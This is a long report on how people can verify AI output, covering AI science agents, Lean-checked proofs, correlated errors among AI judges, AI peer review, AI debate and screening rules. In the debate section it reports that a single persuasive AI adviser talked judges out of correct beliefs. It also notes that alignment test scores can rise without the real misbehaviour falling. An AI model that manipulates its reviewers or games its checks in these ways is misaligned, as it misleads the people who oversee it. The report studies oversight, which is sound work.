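The findings that were easiest to confirm added the least new knowledge. Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight matched results that human researchers had already obtained but Kosmos had not seen. In one, Kosmos analysed how cooling changes the chemistry of mouse brains, and its estimates for the 15 leading substances were almost identical to the human team's. This is good evidence that Kosmos can analyse data correctly.

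Kosmos's most original finding was a possible reason why certain brain cells become vulnerable with age, which the scientists who collected the data had not identified. Mitchener and colleagues had no result from human researchers to compare it with, so they looked for the same pattern in other data from mice and from people with Alzheimer's disease, and found it, though more weakly in the mice. New data provide a real test, but the team used one of the AI agents that Kosmos relies on and asked it to confirm the claim, so the agent could repeat Kosmos's mistakes.

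### An independent test of Kosmos

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. One hypothesis named two genes, so the table has four rows. The researchers compared each gene or group of genes with thousands of random alternatives from the same data.

| What Kosmos proposed | Result | Random alternatives that did at least as well | Verdict |
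|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to such damage | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 76% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a set of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another set | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.4% | Supported |
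| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Ranked patients correctly 61% of the time (guessing gives 50%) | 2% for ranking, 37% for size of effect | Uncertain |

The hypothesis about p53 sounds the most plausible, because biologists already know that DNA damage activates this protein. A reviewer judging by plausibility might well have approved it. Radiation biologists do not usually suspect the gene CDO1, yet it did best in the test.

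The evidence for CDO1 is weaker than it looks, though. If Kosmos found the gene by searching the data for strong correlations, it would inevitably have picked one that stood out. In the random comparison, 39 of 10,000 other genes did at least as well. A test on the same data that suggested a claim can show that the claim is no better than chance, but confirming the claim takes new data. The p53 hypothesis could still be true, because four cell lines are too few to rule out a correlation.

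### An enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Other biologists can search the same databases to confirm that the DNA pattern exists, but they need laboratory experiments to learn what the enzymes do and whether they are useful.

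The discovery's novelty is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a University of Copenhagen expert's claim that the finding matched work his team had shared with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. If the two groups reached the result independently, their agreement is evidence that the pattern is real, although it makes the discovery less original. The agreement is much weaker evidence if Claude drew on the Copenhagen work. An outside reviewer who didn't know about the unpublished research could easily have overestimated the finding's novelty.

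### Mathematical results that are easier to check

Most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. AI systems may be better at such problems, but people also recognise a discovery sooner when they can check it quickly. Equally good ideas in slower fields may not have been tested yet.

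The clearest example is the Jacobian conjecture, which was about polynomial maps, functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

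A mathematician checks such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one output back to both inputs. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

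The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took more work to check. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. A single arrangement of points cannot refute a claim about growth, so the disproof had to cover ever larger arrangements, and readers had to follow the argument.

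The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In the trials with planted errors, peer reviewers missed about two-thirds of major mistakes. At that rate, nine readers working independently would all miss a fatal error less than 3% of the time. Mathematicians checking a famous result presumably read more carefully than those reviewers did, but they may share blind spots, which would make nine readings less reassuring.

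### What Lean checks and what people must still check

A proof checker removes much of this dependence on readers. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

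The problem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, it is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and column. A table with 20 rows has more than two billion billion such products. The theorem implies that, as the table grows, no shortcut can keep the number of additions and multiplications within a polynomial limit, such as the square or cube of the table's size.

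Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small central part of the software, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. It applies the same rules to every proof, so an unfamiliar method doesn't make an error easier to miss. A false proof could pass if the kernel had a bug or if the author had added an unproved assumption, but Lean can list the assumptions a proof relies on.

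Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Suppose someone writing VP ≠ VNP for Lean accidentally left multiplication out of the permitted operations. Addition alone can't produce even ad + bc from its four numbers, so it would be true, and easy to prove, that no short calculation gives the permanent. Lean would accept that proof, although it would not prove VP ≠ VNP.

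Lean's conventions can cause smaller mismatches, so a statement that looks correct to a mathematician may mean something slightly different in Lean. For example, its ordinary subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives 0 for 3 − 5, because negative numbers aren't included.

People therefore have to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. They can also test the definitions on simple cases. For example, trying to prove in Lean that the permitted operations can produce ad + bc would expose the missing multiplication.

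For a famous problem, checking the theorem's statement is far easier than reviewing the proof. Experts had discussed VP and VNP for over four decades, so they knew what the statement should look like. Lean could check the proof, which was the new part. If an AI system proposed a new theorem built on its own definitions, experts would have less to compare it with. They would also have to decide whether the theorem was interesting, which Lean can't do.

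Automatic tests in other fields can also check something different from what people want to know. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in language models, using automatic tests to measure progress. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for how models misbehave in the real world. A method could improve the scores without reducing that misbehavior.

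### Why novelty matters less when there is an independent check

The table compares what experts can do when they first see each kind of output with what it takes to settle the matter.

| AI output | What experts can do at first | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Idea for an experiment | Estimate whether it will work | Running it, which took about 103 hours per idea for Si and colleagues |
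| Interpretation of data | Judge whether it is plausible | New data or further experiments |
| Enzyme system of unknown function | Confirm that the DNA pattern exists | Laboratory experiments |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Check it directly | A short calculation |
| Proof written for Lean | Check the statement and definitions | Lean's check of the proof, once people agree on the statement |
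| Claim that a result is important | Give an opinion | Possibly years of later research, and perhaps nothing |

The mathematical results were at least as novel as the research ideas, since they settled questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. Yet reviewers could confirm the results by calculation, careful reading or a proof checker. Novelty prevents reliable review mainly when the truth of a claim depends on a long experiment, or when reviewers must judge how much a result matters.

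In those cases, reviewers still have to choose what to pursue. Carrying out 100 ideas at the pace of the researchers in Si and colleagues' study would take more than 10,000 hours, while the experts who reviewed the finished papers spent less than an hour on each. A laboratory with hundreds of AI proposals will therefore rely on expert opinion to choose a few to test and discard the rest. It will find out if a chosen idea fails, but it will probably never learn that a discarded idea would have worked.

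## Trials of ways to improve review

Pay and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers, but only on puzzles that many of them could solve unaided. Reviewers who can't work out the answer need outside help. Researchers have tried telling them which outputs to doubt, changing when they see the AI's answer, giving them a second AI system that looks for faults or argues the opposite case, and writing tests before the AI starts work.

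A remedy for the review of novel output must help people catch errors they would otherwise miss, without making them reject correct outputs that surprise them. Most trials have measured only the errors caught.

### Ratings that tell reviewers which answers to doubt

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested their warning cues in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with AI recommendations, three of which contained errors. One group also saw a statement of the AI's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating averaged from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without cues.

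If the cues did not affect scores on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points. But the average would be the same if they had helped more on the flawed cases and also led physicians to reject some sound advice. It is also hard to tell which cue raised the scores. A statement of general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more or less suspicious in general, but only the rating can show them which recommendation to doubt.

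The rating doesn't depend on what the physician knows, so it could help with advice that is new to them, but only if the rating models detect the error. In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues wrote the errors themselves, and a model has a fair chance of detecting a mistake that a person inserted. It is less likely to detect one that another language model made unprompted, because it may make the same mistake.

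Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models, all released in 2024 or 2025, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

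effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ].

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three rating models would be equivalent to 1.7. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent models of the same accuracy.

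Using different AI models as judges only partly reduces the errors they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and neither a different model family nor a different style of prompt removed the shared errors. Some of the counted errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people often disagreed about the sentences being judged too. The judges' errors could also be more or less correlated on medical advice.

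An invented example shows how shared errors could make ratings harmful. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors, and a reviewer without ratings catches five. With ratings, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors that the rating models flag as doubtful and 20% of those they mark as safe. If the models flag seven of the ten errors, the reviewer catches 6.2 on average. If they flag only four, the reviewer catches 4.4, fewer than without ratings.

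A different risk is that models may rate correct but unusual advice as doubtful if they would never have given it, which would give the physician one more reason to reject it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People might resist wrong advice better if they had to form their own view first. Researchers tested this with software marks on mammograms in two laboratory experiments, each with 20 students. The students learned to recognise breast masses, then searched 1,000 images in each condition. A tenth of the images contained a cancer, and the marks were sometimes in the wrong place.

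In one experiment, the students saw the software's marks either from the start or only after giving an answer. Answering first cut the share of cancers they missed from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit came from images where the software had marked the wrong spot. Where it had marked the cancer, students who answered first missed 11%, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start. They may have been reluctant to change their first answer.

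In the other experiment, students could choose whether to see the marks after their first answer. This lowered false alarms from 30% to 17% compared with showing the marks from the start, but raised misses from 26% to 32%. The students asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when the image contained a cancer; a student who had overlooked a cancer had no particular reason to ask for help.

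AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a stricter version that Drew and colleagues tried. Thirty-one students searched images for the letter T among similar shapes, and the software showed its assessment of a region only after the student selected it. This produced a small benefit when a tenth of the images contained a T and none when half did. The software's misses also stopped influencing the students. But such a system can't draw attention to a place the reader never considered, as the software did in the case of the Swedish woman with the 9-millimetre tumour.

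Students' quick looks at images are weak evidence of what radiologists do. But the London readers in Warren and colleagues' study also looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks, and they dismissed its correct recalls of women with interval or next-round cancers about as often as its false recalls. Judging first seems to protect people from wrong advice they know enough to reject, but there is little sign that it helps them accept a correct finding they can't see for themselves.

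### AI systems that look for errors

An AI system can also point to particular faults. Checking whether a reported fault is real is usually easier for the reviewer than searching a whole document for faults.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

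Litvak describes the systems as only partly correlated in what they find, but all 11 set-ups on the leaderboard missed the same seven errors in 100. If they had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed only about one in 6,500.

All seven of those errors were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the most flattering. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. A checklist of required items would make omissions visible, but only for items that somebody had thought to include.

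People would also have a lot of comments to read. GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments, and the 11 set-ups together produced 3,641 on the ten papers, although many must repeat one another. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may describe real flaws in the original papers and others may be wrong, but Litvak did not measure false positives.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did check individual comments. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, covering the physical, biological and health sciences. They judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

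GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five points per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A reviewer who lists only the most serious problems has fewer trivial ones to lower the score.

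About 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised. This is the best evidence that AI comments can widen a review beyond the errors people already look for. But a panel of AI reviewers would add less than its size suggests, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of points, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

The AI reviewers' most common weaknesses included a poor grasp of the methods that particular subfields accept. An AI reviewer might therefore object to a sound but unusual method, and an editor from outside the subfield might believe the objection. Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark that automatically applies the scientists' criteria, to track whether AI reviewers improve. The best of three newer models scored 50.5% on F1, which combines the share of relevant items a system finds with the share of its selections that are right.

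Neither benchmark measured whether editors or authors made better decisions after reading the AI's comments. This matters because a correct objection helps only if people can confirm it. Even if an AI had pointed out the mistake in Dong and colleagues' meiosis video, the experts who missed it might still have had to look up the biology to check the objection.

### Debate between AI systems

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. The idea is that a false claim is hard to defend against an equally capable opponent. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer that may be wrong.

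*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were not experts, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. They chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

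| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, several judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both increases with debate were statistically significant. However, the single judges began well below the 50% expected from guessing. Based on the published percentages, there were probably about 90 of them, so their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining judges' votes worked better, and letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve the results further.

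The judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements. An organisation could act on those answers but would need another way to settle the rest.

Earlier results were mixed, as Carro and colleagues recount. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues reported that AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly when the debaters had no such extra information.

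*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with AI debate than with a single AI adviser. When an adviser argued against the beliefs of judges with mainstream views, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A single persuasive AI can therefore talk people out of correct beliefs, and an opposing AI gives them some protection.

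Unlike most remedies, debate has helped people judge claims they could not assess from their own knowledge. But experts had already settled those claims, and the debaters probably knew the answers. Debate might help much less with an untested research idea, where neither debater knows the right answer.

AI judges are not a dependable substitute for human judges. In tests without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, but the small model Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In discussions among copies of the same model, an outnumbered judge was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.

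### Tests written before the code exists

With ratings, comments and debates, the reviewer still has to decide whether to believe an AI system. Writing a test avoids this by defining what counts as correct before anyone sees the output. In software, a test might require that when ten items are shown five to a page, the second page contains items six to ten. The computer then runs the code and reports whether it passes.

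Zietsman (March 2026) compared tests of this kind with AI review in three small experiments. Each experiment used five short programs with one planted bug apiece, and each AI model reviewed every program five times. The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time.

The bugs in the second set broke specialised rules that the code did not mention. Claude always found three of them and found a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, in a program that estimated interest rates between two dates by a method that bond markets don't use. The code was tidy and worked as written, so only someone who knew the market's convention could tell that it was wrong.

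Four models reviewed the third set, again without the rules. The table shows how many times out of five each model found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that aircraft must keep in reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the energy industry's "gas day" begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
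| Check digit in ships' identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel program had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude's five reviews all gave the swapped values as the official rule. Averaging the ratings from Claude, Codex and Gemini would have combined ratings from two models that missed the error and one that detected it. All three would have missed the error in the medical codes.

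The prewritten tests caught every bug, but they were almost certain to, because their author knew where the bugs were. Zietsman acknowledges this and calls the results directional. The experiments do show how much AI review can depend on whether a model knows an unstated rule. In the first run of the second experiment, comments in the code happened to state the rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Writing a rule down can therefore help a reviewer even before anyone turns it into a test.

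Tests suit novel output well in one respect, because a program that uses an unexpected method passes as easily as a conventional one if it gives the right results. But tests catch only violations of rules that someone thought to write down, so they can miss unexpected kinds of error.

### What software proofs cover

A proof can cover far more cases than a list of tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In the process, it found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

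The proofs started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Unlike a fuzz test, which can try only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its limits. Reviewers don't need to understand how Claude reached the proof because a program checks it, as Lean does in mathematics.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that those test programs never use. They show only that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so a tax program could meet the same standard and still calculate everyone's tax wrongly.

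Such a program has a logic bug, which means it breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It tests four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. But someone has to know the rule to confirm that the software breaks it, as with Zietsman's interest rates.

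Errors can also lie in the software around the proved code. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, with many inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

A proof may also establish nothing useful. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about AI-written proofs: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proof is tied to a stated requirement, and whether that requirement matches what people wanted. If an AI system writes a requirement that is true of every possible input, any program meets it. Automatic checks can answer the first question and help with the second, but the third needs someone who knows what the software is for.

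*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a project in which an Anthropic developer had Claude write a formal version of one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not evidence that the remaining code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to choosing the requirements and assumptions.

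Mathematicians faced the same problem in September 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that writing the proof in Lean and checking it took 17 hours. Mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report later that month, partly to establish that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

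## Rules for deployment that follow from the evidence

Laws and professional rules already require human review in many settings. The four examined here set out what reviewers must understand, be able to do or answer for, but none sets a minimum share of errors they must catch.

### What current rules assume about reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (current text, European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

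These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. An annotated copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

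Article 14 treats over-reliance as something that awareness can reduce. Awareness may help a reviewer who has stopped looking for errors, but a radiologist who knows about automation bias still can't see a tumour that left no recognisable sign. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite failure, dismissing correct output.

The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person rejects half of all wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, a wrong match gets past both of them 25% of the time. If the same resemblances fool them both, that rises to 50%, the same as with one person.

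The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical decision-support software as a device unless it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data.

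A doctor can understand the basis for a recommendation and still not notice that it is wrong. But the FDA already sorts software partly by how well a doctor could check it. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because doctors are unlikely to have time for a review, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical". Software that analyses medical images, including mammograms, always counts as a device. So does a tool that predicts heart disease partly from genetic variants with no established relevance.

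State medical boards regulate the doctors who use the software. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents 71 of these boards, according to JD Supra. Its non-binding policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Under the policy, doctors should be ready to justify following a recommendation, even if the algorithm is too complex for anyone to explain, and should document why they departed from one.

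This policy assumes that doctors can form their own view of every recommendation. When software marks a tumour where a radiologist sees nothing, the radiologist's only reason to agree is that the software is often right in such cases. If boards don't accept that reason, doctors will find it easier to defend dismissing novel findings than following them up. The FSMB also recommends that hospitals give doctors performance reports on each tool, and these could give the radiologist evidence for agreeing.

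Sam Ashoo, a physician, asks in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) whether doctors can still verify AI output as the boards expect. In a study Ashoo describes, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tests authors' understanding more directly by requiring each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC 2027's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI tools make it much easier to write papers on important questions without understanding them. Under the 2027 *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

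Authors are the first reviewers of an AI-written paper, and those who can't explain it probably haven't checked it properly. But someone can explain a wrong proof fluently, or struggle to explain a correct one because its method is unfamiliar. The organisers also have another reason for the rule: they want speakers who can answer questions. A proof that Lean has checked is better evidence of a theorem's truth than a good talk is.

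### Sort outputs by checkability as well as stakes

The AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. However, errors aren't easier to find when they matter more. Junior clinicians in the study Ashoo describes detected no more false statements when the clinical stakes were higher. Organisations should therefore also ask how well anyone can check an output.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
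|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Check a sample. | Use the output and follow up a sample later. |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | Check every output. | Pay for an independent check, act in small steps, or don't act. |

A single document can contain claims of several of these types, so it is better to sort the important claims separately than to label the whole document "easy" or "hard". Ashoo divides the checking of an AI answer into three tasks: confirming that the sources exist and contain what the AI claims, judging whether the AI interpreted them correctly, and judging whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Looking up a source is straightforward, but the conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is right, and a doctor may have to redo the whole analysis to find out.

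Sorting outputs by how easily they can be checked takes expert time. It also fails when a check looks decisive but measures the wrong thing, as when code passes tests for a requirement that nobody wanted. Experts should therefore occasionally examine a few outputs that have passed an easy check.

### Send disagreements to an independent check

The London radiologists could not tell the AI's correct recalls of overlooked cancers from its false ones, so another look at the same image might not have helped. An MRI scan might have helped, but it costs money and can cause harm.

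Suppose software marks a possible tumour on a mammogram where no radiologist sees anything, and a follow-up scan would show whether one is there. The numbers here are invented. The scan costs $500, including an allowance for the woman's anxiety and any physical harm, and finding a cancer now instead of later is worth $25,000. Three in 100 such marks are correct.

Scanning 1,000 women with these marks costs $500,000 and finds 30 cancers, worth $750,000, for a net gain of $250,000. The alternative is to let a reviewer choose who gets a scan. Let p be the probability that a mark is correct, T the cost of the test and B the value of finding a cancer. As before, H and F are the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, here the shares of wrong and correct marks dismissed. Testing everyone is better than relying on the reviewer when

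p × F × (B − T) > (1 − p) × H × T.

The left side is the value of the cancers the reviewer would miss, and the right side is the cost of the unnecessary tests the reviewer would prevent. This is the net-value formula from the theory section, without the cost of the reviewer's time. Testing everyone therefore becomes the better choice when p is above

H × T ÷ [H × T + F × (B − T)].

| Invented reviewer | Wrong marks dismissed (H) | Correct marks dismissed (F) | Net gain per 1,000 marks if 3% are correct | Testing everyone is better when p is above |
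|---|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | 75% | 75% | $62,500 | 2.0% |
| Weak | 70% | 50% | $222,000 | 2.8% |
| Good | 80% | 20% | $491,000 | 7.5% |

When 3% of the marks are correct, testing everyone gains more than relying on the weak reviewer, but relying on the good reviewer gains almost twice as much as testing everyone. A reviewer at chance is never the best option, because testing everyone is better when more than 2% of marks are correct (T ÷ B), and testing no one is better when fewer are. The good reviewer is the best option when between about 0.5% and 7.5% of marks are correct.

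In the Stockholm trial, 1% of the flags raised only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis. The true share might be as high as 3%, not counting cancers found at the next screening, if the trial's software also flagged as many interval cancers as the earlier estimate suggests. If reviewers do no better than chance at judging these flags, testing everyone flagged only by the AI is worthwhile only if finding a cancer early is worth at least 100 times the cost and harm of a test, or 33 times if the share is 3%.

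The calculation assumes that the test is always right and that there are enough scanners. If a hospital can scan only 200 of the 1,000 women, it still needs the AI's score or a reviewer's opinion to choose which ones. The hospital also needs to know p, which it can learn only by following up marks that its reviewers dismissed. Some claims have no affordable test.

### Screening designs in which AI decides alone when it is confident

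Some screening designs instead use the AI's confidence to decide which images need a radiologist. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes one that Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested on 41,469 old mammograms. For each image, the AI estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. When it was confident, it cleared or recalled the woman without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the remaining images.

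Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations. According to Healthcare in Europe, the design would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled about 24 women per 1,000, much the same as ordinary double reading. The AI separated cancers from healthy cases better when it was confident (AUC 0.96) than when it was not (0.87).

In this design, no one can dismiss a confident AI recall on the grounds that they see nothing on the image. But Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations the AI was uncertain about. The design therefore saves work on clear cases and leaves people with the cases they most often get wrong. Some of those cases might benefit more from another kind of test.

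The AI's confidence can also be misplaced. It would have confidently cleared a 52-year-old woman with an early form of breast cancer. One of the two original radiologists had suspected the cancer, and arbitration led to her recall. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Verboom said that screening is "not there yet" for sending women home without a radiologist seeing their images.

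*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which an AI system scored from 1 to 10, to estimate the effect of different cut-offs. In the table, radiologists read only the examinations the AI did not clear.

| Examinations the AI clears alone | Women recalled | Cancers detected at screening |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary double reading) | 3.2% | 0.61% |
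| Scores 1 to 5 | 2.6% | 0.60% |
| Scores 1 to 9 | 1.2% | 0.53% |

Clearing the lower half of the scores would have halved the reading work and missed few cancers, but clearing everything below 10 would have missed about one in eight. The paper estimates that the 0.60% could rise to 0.63% if screening also detected the interval cancers that reached the consensus discussion. But radiologists would have to accept those findings, and the London readers dismissed most of them.

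*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a design that hides the AI's classification from the radiologist who reads the uncertain and suspicious images. A safety net then flags images that the AI classifies as cancerous with high confidence. The radiologist can therefore form an independent view, and strong AI findings still get a second look.

### Record the reviewer's own answer first

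Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's protects some reviewers from wrong advice. If a reviewer still approves a wrong output, the written answer shows whether they had the right answer and gave it up or never had it. Reviewers who gave up a right answer may need more time or an incentive to trust their own work, while those who never had it need outside evidence.

Such a record would also suit FSMB's policy, because a view the reviewer writes down before seeing the AI's recommendation is more informative than reasons written afterwards. But asking for a first answer on every case makes reviewers do much of the work the AI was meant to save. Organisations could ask for one only on a random tenth of cases and on those with the most at stake.

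The rule works badly for long outputs, since nobody can write their own version of a large program before reviewing it. Reviewers could still list what the program must do and which faults would be most harmful. They may also defend their first answer against a correct finding. Sending the disagreement to a second person who has not seen the AI's answer, as in the calculation by Berger and colleagues, would avoid this but take more staff time.

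### Measure what reviewers catch and what they dismiss

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' hit rate by planting known errors, provided it removes them before they take effect. It needs to plant a fair number to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%.

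A test of reviewers that contains only planted errors would reward those who object to everything, so it should also include correct outputs that reviewers are likely to find surprising. A screening programme could use old mammograms on which readers had missed a cancer and the AI had marked the right spot. It could mix these with mammograms with false marks and count how often reviewers dismissed each kind of mark.

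Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as in the experiments, so the organisation should also follow up real decisions, including rejections.

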